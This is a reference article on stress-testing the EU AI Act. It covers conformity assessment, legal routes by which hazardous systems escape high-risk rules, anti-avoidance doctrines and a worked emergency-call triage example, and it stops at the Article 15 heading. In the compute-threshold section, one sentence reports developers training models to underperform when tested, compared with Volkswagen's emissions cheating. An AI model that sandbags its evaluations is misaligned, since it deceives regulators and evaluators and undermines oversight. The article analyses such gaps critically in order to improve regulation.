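# Stress-testing AI regulations by building systems that comply but remain unsafe

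## Conformity assessment and the gap between compliant and safe

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, or the organisation behind it, meets a set of written requirements. In the European Union, makers of lifts, toys, machinery and medical devices go through some version of it before they put the CE mark on their products and sell them. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, brings AI into the same system. The law scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart". Companies can also seek voluntary certification, such as under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

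All these regimes rest on the inference that a product that meets the requirements is safe enough to sell. In a stress test, someone checks this inference by trying to get a hazardous system, or a false file about one, through the regime and recording where it gets through.

### The AI Act's risk classes and timetable

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next level is high-risk systems, which a provider may sell only after a conformity assessment. (The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under their own name.) Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements. Most AI falls into the lowest level and faces no specific requirements. General-purpose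 AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products like ChatGPT, have a separate chapter and need no conformity assessment before release.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system becomes high-risk. The first is that its use, such as sorting CVs, is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and similar areas. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU product law in Annex I that requires assessment by an outside body, as with an AI function in a surgical robot.

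None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessors. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the two in 2030, which are from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

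| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose AI providers; national authorities and EU governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the bans and of the general-purpose AI rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
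| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems |

No provider has yet had to take a high-risk system through the Act's conformity assessment procedure, so evidence on how well it works on a hazardous system has to come from the legal text, older product regimes and experiments.

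### From requirement to market

Parliament and Council wrote the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and left the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft at the Commission's request. The Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the matching requirement until someone shows otherwise. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission described manufacturers who rely on a cited standard as "automatically deemed compliant". If the drafters overlook a hazard, a product that follows the standard gets the presumption even if it has that hazard.

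So far the Act has one such standard, EN 18286. It covers quality management systems, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews a company uses to control the quality of what it makes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The other standards were still in development that month, after two missed deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. The only presumption of conformity available so far therefore concerns how a company organises itself, not how its system behaves.

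Next, the provider gathers evidence: technical documentation, test results, and a quality management system that includes a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The provider chooses and runs most of the tests, so an assessor works largely from material the provider produced.

Who the assessor is depends on the kind of system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page gives these rules:

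- For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider assesses itself. The Act calls this "internal control" and sets it out in Annex VI.
- For biometric systems, the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must use the notified body, under Annex VII.
- For AI in regulated products, the provider follows whatever procedure the product law already prescribes, with the AI requirements added.

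A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. It reviews the quality management system and the documentation, and it may run its own tests. A national accreditation body usually certifies the notified body's competence. When police or immigration authorities are to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority, which is a public authority, acts as the notified body.

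The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. If a notified body took part, it issues a certificate, but the provider is still responsible for the declaration.

The last step comes after sale, when the provider monitors the system in use and national market surveillance authorities can intervene. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains that they may demand documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, and it calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider foresaw and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

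### Rules on design, outcomes and management

The kind of rule determines how much a compliant firm can still get wrong. A design rule, which lawyers also call prescriptive, specifies the means, such as which material to use or which variable to leave out. The firm decides little, and the regulator has to know in advance which designs are dangerous. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A developer can comply fully and still produce a model that discriminates, because the model can learn to do so from zip codes, which correlate with race.

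A performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The standard works only if the test measures that result well. Coglianese and Crum (2025) think such tests still work where AI does a narrow job. An AI-assisted brake, for example, can take the same test as any other brake. General-purpose models are harder to test. *Regulating Multifunctionality* compares them to a Swiss army knife whose uses nobody can list in advance. A regulator cannot write a performance test for a use that nobody has thought of.

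Management-based rules require a firm to run a process for identifying its risks, deciding what to do about them, keeping records and reviewing the results. The firm supplies most of the content, often including the level of risk it will accept. Coglianese and Crum recommend this kind of rule for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for the other two kinds, and they point to its record in other industries with the same problem. Their case against the alternatives is strong, but a management rule may still fail to stop a particular dangerous product. They acknowledge this by comparing such rules to a dog's leash, which protects passers-by only while someone keeps a firm grip on it. A careless or cynical firm can produce the paperwork of a good process without controlling its risks.

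The AI Act mixes different kinds of rules. Coglianese and Crum classify its provision on the statistical properties of training data as a fixed standard, while its requirement to keep a quality management system is clearly a management rule. A system can therefore satisfy different parts of the Act for different reasons, some of which have little to do with how it behaves.

### Four combinations

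Compliance and safety are separate properties, so a system can have both, either or neither. CV-sorting software, for example, may meet the requirements and treat applicants fairly, as the legislator hopes. It may do neither, in which case the regime should stop it. It may treat applicants fairly even though its provider never finished the technical documentation, in which case the rule imposes a burden without preventing harm. Or it may meet every requirement and still reject good candidates from one part of town.

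This section concerns the last case, a compliant-but-unsafe system, which meets every requirement applied to it but still carries a serious hazard that the rule was meant to prevent. The hazard must be serious because every product keeps some residual risk after its safeguards are in place. It must also be one the rule was meant to prevent, because a rule hasn't failed if it allows a harm that the legislator never set out to prevent. The definition counts only the requirements applied to the system, and a dangerous system that falls outside the high-risk class may have almost none to meet.

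The EU's legislators expected some compliant systems to be unsafe. The European Commission's *Article 82* page reproduces a provision titled "Compliant AI systems which present a risk". If a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the risk from every copy on the EU market. The member state informs the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. A recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also lets authorities act against systems outside the high-risk class if they present a risk. Authorities can use these powers only after they notice the hazard, by which time people are already using the system.

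Jacobs and colleagues explain that passing the earlier steps gives less assurance for AI than for most products, because a system that keeps learning can get worse after the inspection and nobody can fully predict a black-box system's behaviour from a single inspection. They conclude that an assessor should examine the organisation as well as the system, and that someone should keep checking both while the system is in use. Annex VII largely provides for this, but under internal control the provider checks its own quality management system once, and no outside audit follows. Some product laws let an assessor examine the product without examining the quality management system. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have added an audit of the quality management system but, as Jacobs and colleagues read it, would also have allowed some assessments to cover only the organisation,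 with no mandatory test of the system.

All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which supervises assessors, so one might expect them to favour more outside assessment. But anyone can check the gaps they describe against the legal text. They advise providers that in many cases they cannot conclude from a completed assessment that a system meets all mandatory product safety requirements.

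### Two kinds of stress test

In one kind of stress test, the tester looks for a design that satisfies the text of the rule but is still dangerous, then describes it truthfully in the filing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) takes a similar approach to the AI Act. It borrows "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, from computer security. It considers only avoision, legal scholars' term for conduct that follows the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and benefits the firm. If a truthfully described design passes, the rule itself has a gap and must be rewritten, because better inspectors would not have closed it.

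In the other kind of test, the tester files false information, such as an invented company, fabricated test results, or a certificate for a product that does not exist, to see whether anyone checks. If the filing is accepted, that shows weak enforcement, and the remedy is more checking by people with the time and skill to do it. It shows little about the wording of the rule, which may clearly forbid the product.

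Suppose a tester submits an honest file on a hazardous system and the notified body approves it. The rule may permit the system, or the reviewer may have missed a breach. The tester cannot determine which from the approval alone, and so needs an independent judgement, made before the submission, on whether the system complies.

Under internal control, which applies to most Annex III uses, no outside assessor reviews the file before sale. A covert test using a false file could therefore only measure whether market surveillance authorities catch the system later.

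### Four routes through

A hazardous system can pass a conformity regime by four routes, and it may use more than one.

An unsafe system can stay outside the strict rules. Under the 2026 amendments, for example, whether an AI component counts as a safety component now depends on its intended purpose, which the provider determines, according to the European Union regulation's recitals. A component meant solely for convenience or automation doesn't count, although its failure might still hurt someone.

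If a rule prescribes a process but lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable, a provider that accepts a high level of risk can follow every step and still release a dangerous system.

An unsafe system can pass tests that do not reflect how it will be used. Jacobs and colleagues mention systems that grow more biased over time through skewed feedback from their own results. A test before sale would not detect this problem because it would not have developed yet.

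An unsafe system can also pass because its assessor is weak. Critics of the Act cited by Jacobs and colleagues object that notified bodies are private firms under contract to the companies they assess. Under internal control, the provider assesses itself. Article 43 allows the Commission to move Annex III uses from internal control to assessment by a notified body. In deciding, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces harm, and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take on the work. A stress test could supply evidence on the first point. Otherwise, the Commission will have to wait for that evidence until providers begin assessing themselves in earnest in late 2027.

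## How a risky system can stay outside the strict rules

A provider who keeps a system out of the high-risk class needs no conformity assessment, however dangerous the system is. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act costs as much as €400,000 for some systems and adds up to 17% to development costs. Because of these costs and the Act's heavy fines, they expect firms to look for legal ways around it.

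Their paper is the fullest published attempt to red-team the Act's text. It sorts avoision strategies, which follow the letter of the Act but defeat its purpose to the firm's benefit, into three tiers. In the scope tier, a firm takes its system outside the Act altogether. In the exemptions tier, it fits its work into one of the Act's exemptions. In the categories tier, it accepts that the Act applies but moves its system into a class with lighter duties.

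Nearly all of these strategies are hypotheses. Firms are still working out how to respond to the Act, so Yew and colleagues argue mostly by analogy with other fields of law. They add that no court has interpreted the Act yet and that some strategies may prove implausible once a court does.

### Scope

The Act covers "machine-based" systems that have some autonomy. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could place a person between the model and the decision, then argue that the arrangement as a whole no longer fits this definition. The harm would remain, because people tend to over-rely on AI advice and pass on its errors and biases. But the legal argument looks weak. The definition includes systems that produce "recommendations", and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which would be pointless if human involvement took a system out of scope.

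Adding a layer of ordinary software may work better, because the Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. For example, a firm could have an AI model score video interviews and pass the scores to a simple program that rejects everyone below 60. Any bias in the scores would carry over to the rejections. Yew and colleagues call this tactic "reverse AI washing", after the practice of marketing ordinary software as AI.

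A foreign firm can also argue that it falls outside the Act's geographic scope. The Act applies to foreign firms when the output of their AI is used in the EU. If staff abroad read the output and send only their own decision to Europe, the firm can argue that no AI output crossed the border. According to a recital, the Act covers foreign firms to prevent circumvention, which would count against this argument. In a case under an Illinois law on biometric data, Google similarly argued that its processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

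The historical parallel for this tier is the EU's regulation of genetically modified organisms. When it began, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Breeders had already been using these methods for decades before the EU's first rules in 1990, so the case is better evidence that a rule can leave out an equivalent technique than that firms will invent one to escape the rule.

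### Exemptions

The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and it does not clearly exclude commercial research from this exemption. A company could therefore label product work as research. Much of the harm Yew and colleagues fear from this is to competition, such as firms hoarding talent and patents. The strategy that matters most for safety is what they call willful blindness, in which a firm builds unregulated data sets or models as research, knowing that some will probably leak into its products.

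Their parallel is Japan's whaling. International rules allowed the killing of whales for research, and Japan killed about 330 a year under that heading.

Open-source systems also have an exemption, but it does not cover high-risk systems, banned practices or systems with transparency duties, so an open licence would not exempt a dangerous CV-sorting tool. Providers of general-purpose models benefit more, because they can skip some documentation if they publish the weights and the model is not classed as having systemic risk. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could claim the exemption while releasing a model without its safety classifiers, or one that few others can afford to run.

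### Categories and intended purpose

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider says it is for. A tutoring system sold for use in schools may well fall under Annex III. If the provider instead presents much the same product as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools, the duties are lighter, though the product may reach as many pupils.

A provider can also describe the system's intended purpose narrowly. If a customer then uses the system for a high-risk purpose, the customer legally becomes the provider and takes over the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, sets out the help that the original provider must then give, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should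 turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave an employer legally responsible for a system it cannot examine.

The amendments are stricter about safety components in regulated products. The new Article 6(1b) covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A recital seems to exempt convenience features, but recitals, unlike articles, are not binding, so a dangerous convenience feature should still be covered.

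Providers can avoid the high-risk duties more simply, without relabelling, by releasing a system before the duties start. The duties do not apply to systems already on the market by then, unless the design later changes significantly. Under the amendments, a provider that lawfully sells a single copy of an Annex III system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without a conformity assessment. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, in August 2030. This gives providers of hazardous systems a reason to release them early and then avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the systems safer.

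The parallel for this tier is a small 2001 Chrysler, which the company gave the dimensions of a "light truck", a class with easier environmental rules than passenger cars. Yew and colleagues say Chrysler also imported the car as a passenger vehicle to save tax and then removed the rear seats, but that description fits Ford better. Ford shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats after the vans cleared US customs.

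### The Article 6(3) filter

The Act itself contains a procedure by which providers can take their own systems out of the high-risk class. In the Commission's original draft, every system with a use on the Annex III list was high-risk. Under Article 6(3) of the final text, such a system escapes the class if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
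- improves the result of work a human has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing the human assessment
- performs a task that only prepares for an assessment

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, calls the conditions vague and far-reaching. Her main objection is that a provider can start selling as soon as it has finished its own assessment, without outside confirmation, which she describes as unusual for the EU. The assessment is not public. Authorities can ask for it, but she doubts they have the time or resources to check such claims systematically. The European Parliament's legal office also criticised the filter during the negotiations.

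A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the filter cannot exempt it. Profiling covers most software that scores or ranks individuals, including the CV-sorting tools that critics often have in mind. But software that shapes a decision without scoring anyone can still be exempt. One of the Act's recitals gives document translation as an example of a preparatory task. If a tool mistranslates an asylum seeker's account of how they fled, the official who reads it may see a contradiction and refuse the claim.

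The European Union's 2026 amendments did not change the four conditions. Providers must still document their assessment before sale and enter the system in a public database. The entry no longer includes the countries where the system is on sale or a brief summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk. It gives only the condition the provider relies on and basic details such as the system's name and purpose. A journalist or campaign group can still find out that a provider has used the filter, but has much less information to judge whether the provider was right to use it.

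### Undershooting a compute threshold

Whether a general-purpose model falls under the stricter rules depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Its provider must then carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Below that threshold, the duties mostly concern documentation and copyright.

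Developers can work out in advance which side they will be on. For each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text), training takes about six operations. Two go into computing the model's prediction and four into working out how to correct it. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Those are roughly the published figures for the largest model in Meta's original Llama 3 release, which Wachter lists among the models that fall outside the strict rules. Meta could have trained it on almost 24 trillion tokens and still stayed below the threshold.

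Wachter argued in 2024 that smaller models would soon rival GPT-4, and that the threshold would encourage providers to optimise their models to fit under it without making them less dangerous. Her first prediction came true within months. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on standard benchmarks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. V3 shows that a model this capable can fall below the threshold, but it isn't evidence of avoision, because DeepSeek had other good reasons to limit its use of computing power.

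Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, widens the gap further. Wachter asks whether the large model's training counts towards the small one's total. Suppose a developer trains a "teacher" with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations and is well over the threshold. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of training text at about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 8 × 10^23. Finally, the developer trains an 8-billion-parameter "student" on 15 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes another 7.2 × 10^23. A recital counts the generation of synthetic data as part of a model's training, which brings the student's total to about 1.5 × 10^24, still below the threshold. The total exceeds the threshold only if the teacher's own training also counts, and the recital does not mention that.

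The training total excludes computation at the time of use. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more. Someone can therefore make a model more capable after release by paying for longer reasoning, without changing that total.

The threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. This is a good answer to the arithmetic above, but the Commission has to notice the model first, and a provider under the threshold has no duty to announce itself. Developers can also partly control benchmark results. Yew and colleagues describe developers choosing tests that make a model look weak,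 or training it to underperform when tested, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions during inspections.

### Catching misclassified systems

Article 80 of the Act directly addresses misuse of the Article 6(3) filter. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a system classified as not high-risk is in fact high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If it finds an error, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance. The provider faces a fine if it fails to do so in time, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements. A provider who made an honest mistake, or whose motive nobody can prove, therefore only has to bring the system into compliance by the deadline.

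The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher and smaller ones whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendments extend the lower cap to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms. If compliance costs the estimated €400,000, and a provider who is caught pays both that and the maximum fine, then a company facing a €15 million fine loses more on average by misclassifying a system than by complying when the chance of being caught and fined is above about 3%. For a company with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine is €150,000, and that chance would have to be above about 73%. The €400,000 is a high estimate, and the calculation leaves out lost sales and damage to reputation, but the penalty probably still does little to deter the small firms that find compliance hardest to afford.

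Article 80 covers only systems that a provider has exempted through the filter. If a firm claims that its product is not an AI system at all, or that its use is not on the Annex III list, authorities have to rely on their general powers.

### Courts that look at purpose

Judges may reject a classification that fits the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. The EU's Court of Justice interprets legislation in light of its purpose and has a doctrine of abuse of law. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had exported starch products to Switzerland, collected an EU export subsidy and brought the goods straight back, meeting every formal condition. The Court held that authorities could recover the money if the rule's purpose had not been achieved and the company had created the conditions artificially to gain the advantage. An AI firm that routes its decisions through staff abroad only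 to avoid the Act might fail the same test. It might not be fined, however, because the Court held in *Halifax* (2006), a case on value-added tax, that a finding of abuse obliges a company to repay what it gained but that a penalty needs a clear legal basis.

Courts also caught up with parts of all three historical examples:

- **Whaling:** In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme, begun in 2005, was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan drew up a new programme with a quota of 333 whales a year, and in 2019 it left the whaling commission and resumed commercial hunting.
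- **Vans:** A US appeals court ruled in 2019, about ten years after Ford's imports began, that the vans were liable for the higher duty on trucks. Ford paid $365 million to settle related claims in 2024.
- **Crops:** The Court of Justice held in 2018 that newer methods of inducing mutations fall under the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms. Older methods with a long safety record stayed exempt.

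Purposive reading works, but slowly. A customs authority loses little by collecting unpaid duty ten years late, but a rejected asylum seeker cannot get those years back.

### A general rule against avoidance

Tax law has dealt with this problem the longest, and many countries have adopted a general rule against avoidance. The UK's general anti-abuse rule, which dates from 2013, applies to arrangements that are abusive and have a tax advantage as a main purpose. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test, because the tax authority must show that nobody could reasonably disagree with its view that the arrangement is unreasonable. Using contrived steps or exploiting a gap in the law counts against the taxpayer. An independent panel gives an opinion on each case, and courts must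 take that opinion into account. Since 2016, the penalty has been 60% of the tax at stake.

The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, was about a company that rewarded its directors in gold. The directors immediately sold the gold for cash, while a long-term promise to pay money into a trust was meant to cancel out the taxable income. The panel found this was not a reasonable course of action.

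The test is deliberately narrow, so the rule stops only extreme schemes. Graham Aaronson, the barrister whose 2011 study for the government led to the rule, rejected a broader version because it would have undermined ordinary tax planning. Businesses would have needed a way to ask in advance whether a transaction was acceptable, at a cost to them and to the tax authority.

A similar rule in the AI Act would probably catch a firm that added a layer of foreign staff solely to escape the Act. It would do little about a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, since staying under a published limit is usually reasonable. Yew and colleagues recommend specific repairs instead of a general rule. These include stating that systems with human or software layers remain in scope, setting criteria for the exemptions, and having outsiders carry out risk assessments. Specific repairs preserve certainty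 better, but each one deals only with a trick that somebody has already thought of.

### Red-teaming for overreach

A flexible rule also gives more power to whoever enforces it. Chilson (2024), a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, tested California's SB 1047 with this worry in mind in *Red Teaming AI Legislation*. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Unlike Yew and colleagues, who imagine a firm that wants to escape a law, Chilson considers how officials might stretch it.

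In one of Chilson's scenarios, set in 2030, a faulty software update causes $400 million of damage in California. A small tool that had checked the update's code relied partly on a large AI model. The bill's threshold for critical harm is $500 million, but it also covers other grave harms "of comparable severity", and an ambitious prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable. The developer has filed all the right documents, but the prosecutor treats the accident itself as the best evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care. Chilson does not say how the case ends, but notes that defendants often settle to avoid expensive litigation, even when convinced the law is on their side. In another scenario, an official who wants to stop AI development opens an investigation each time a company files a safety plan.

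Chilson opposed the bill from the start, and both scenarios depend on courts or companies giving way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who supported the bill, wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that it did "remarkably little" beyond requiring notification and a safety plan, protecting whistleblowers and confirming that companies could be sued. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) divides criticisms of the bill into those that say it would have missed certain harms and those that say it would have slowed development. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a related bill, SB 53, a year later (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025, *Scaling Laws*).

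Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments are mostly cosmetic. If the burden is excessive, more providers will look for a way out of the high-risk class, including some whose systems belong in it.

Chilson's first scenario is also a warning for anyone closing a loophole. A developer can plan to stay below a limit of $500 million or 10^25 operations. The phrase "of comparable severity" makes that harder, but it also leaves a careful developer unsure where the limit is. A drafter who adds such a phrase should therefore test it against both a firm trying to avoid the rules and an official trying to apply them to a harmless firm.

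## Taking a hazardous system through the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements

A provider that accepts the high-risk label has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and run the quality management system described in Article 17. An example invented for this reference shows how far these requirements would stop a dangerous product. The wording of the articles comes from the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act with July's changes.

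### The example

A company sells software that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency for dispatchers. Annex III lists this use as high-risk. The company starts selling in 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun, and does not claim the Article 6(3) exemption.

To test the software, a panel of senior dispatchers listens to recorded calls and decides how urgent each one was. One caller in ten speaks with a strong foreign accent. The software agrees with the panel on only 82% of these callers' calls, compared with 97% of everyone else's, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 82% = 95.5%.

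Suppose also that dispatchers working without the software rank 93% of calls correctly, whoever is calling. In a region with 100,000 calls a year, the errors would be:

| Callers | Calls | Dispatchers' errors | Software's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without a strong accent | 90,000 | 6,300 | 2,700 |
| With a strong accent | 10,000 | 700 | 1,800 |
| All | 100,000 | 7,000 | 4,500 |

The provider can truthfully claim that its software prevents more than a third of ranking errors. But on calls from people with strong accents, the software makes more than twice as many errors as dispatchers do, and some of those callers will wait for an ambulance behind people whose needs are less urgent.

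### Article 9: risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, test the system, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. The risk that remains after these measures must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes that judgment, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard meant to support Article 9, assigns it to the provider.

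The provider also chooses the test. Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds in advance that suit the system's purpose, but it does not specify any. If the provider sets a threshold of 95%, the software passes on overall accuracy but fails on the average of the two groups' scores (89.5%) and on the lower score (82%).

In a minimal risk file, the provider would list lower accuracy for some callers as a risk, name an override button and a warning in the manual as the measures against it, and report that the software passed the 95% threshold. The provider would then declare the residual risk acceptable because the software makes fewer errors than dispatchers do.

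But Article 9(5)(a) requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce the risk through design "in as far as technically feasible". The provider could collect more recordings of callers with strong accents and retrain the software. It could also have the software pass a call to a dispatcher, unranked, whenever its confidence in the transcribed words is low. If that caught every call from someone with a strong accent, dispatchers would get 93% of those right and overall accuracy would rise to 96.6%. A provider that could do this and chose not to has not met Article 9, even if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

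The provider might answer that the extra dispatchers cost too much, but legal scholars disagree about whether cost counts. The Commission's 2021 draft required risks to be reduced "as far as possible", and the final text changed this to as far as technically feasible. Neither phrase mentions cost. The provider might also argue that a warning in the manual is enough, because Article 9(3) covers only risks that can reasonably be reduced through design or "adequate technical information". That argument is weaker, because Article 9(5) requires design changes wherever they are feasible and treats information for users as a separate duty.

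### Article 10: data

The data for training and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Recordings from the region's own call centres, with strong accents in one call out of ten, match the callers exactly. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data from the setting where people will use it is presumed to meet Article 10(4), which requires the data to take local conditions into account. But a data set can match the population and still contain too few examples of a small group for the software to learn from.

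Article 10 also requires the provider to examine its data for biases likely to affect people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. At a minimum, the provider could file a breakdown of the recordings and a note that giving calls with strong accents more weight in training had little effect. Leaving a known gap alone is clearly not appropriate, but it is debatable whether one failed attempt is.

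Privacy law is a weak excuse for not checking the software for accent bias. Accents can reveal ethnic origin, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data, but the new Article 4a lets providers process such data under strict safeguards when they need it to find and correct bias. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments extend this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, so an ambulance service could check the software itself.

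The provider may have a better excuse if it built the software on another company's speech-recognition model and cannot see which voices that company used to train it. Marino, a Cambridge computer scientist who co-wrote *Red Teaming AI Policy*, uses the term "closed-box conundrum" to describe how the Act makes the provider responsible for models and data that it may have no way to inspect. In this example, though, the provider can still measure the problem on its own recordings.

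### Articles 11 to 13: documentation, logs and instructions

Annex IV requires the technical documentation under Article 11 to state the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends it to be used. The provider must also describe foreseeable sources of discrimination, explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, and include dated and signed test reports. Small and mid-sized firms may give the same information in a simpler form.

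A provider that has measured the 82% therefore has to document it. But Annex IV does not specify the groups, so a provider that wants to avoid finding the gap can choose different ones. If strong accents are equally common among men and women, the software scores 95.5% for each sex and the file does not show the gap.

A small test can also hide the system's weakness with strong accents. Of 200 test calls, about 20 would come from callers with strong accents. A score of about 82% on 20 calls is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 93%, so the provider could truthfully write that it has too little data for a reliable figure. An authority shouldn't accept either approach. Accent is an obvious thing to check in software that processes speech, and Article 10 requires the provider to identify gaps in its data and how to address them.

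Still, Annex IV sets no minimum accuracy for any group. A file that reports 82% is as complete as one that reports 97%.

Article 12 requires the system to keep automatic logs. These logs would help investigators reconstruct what the software did with a call, but they do not have to record whether the ranking was right or what the caller sounded like.

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to the buyer to state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may lower it or create risks to health. The instructions need to include results for specific groups only "when appropriate". A provider could try to comply by giving the overall accuracy and warning that it may be lower for callers with strong accents. An authority might well find that incomplete, since the difference is 15 percentage points. If the provider adds that number, it has met Article 13's requirements, and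 the ambulance service can still buy the software.

### Article 14: human oversight

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. On paper, an override button, a stop button and a few pages of training material meet these requirements.

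Whether human oversight would protect callers depends on when the software ranks their calls. If a dispatcher has already spoken to the caller and the software only suggests a priority, the dispatcher can disagree. If the software answers and ranks the calls first, dispatchers have no reason to move up a call at the bottom, because they haven't heard it. The second design probably fails Article 14, because a person cannot effectively oversee a decision without the information needed to question it. The first design probably passes, although busy dispatchers may follow the software's suggestions anyway. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exemptions for some police and border uses.

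Marino points out that people are poor at overseeing AI and that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure explainability, which Article 14 seems to require. Writing in 2024, around the time EU countries endorsed the Act, he advised the standards bodies not to set requirements that the best researchers cannot yet foresee how to meet. That advice is sensible, but following it makes it more likely that a provider can meet the oversight standard with buttons and training material.

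### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

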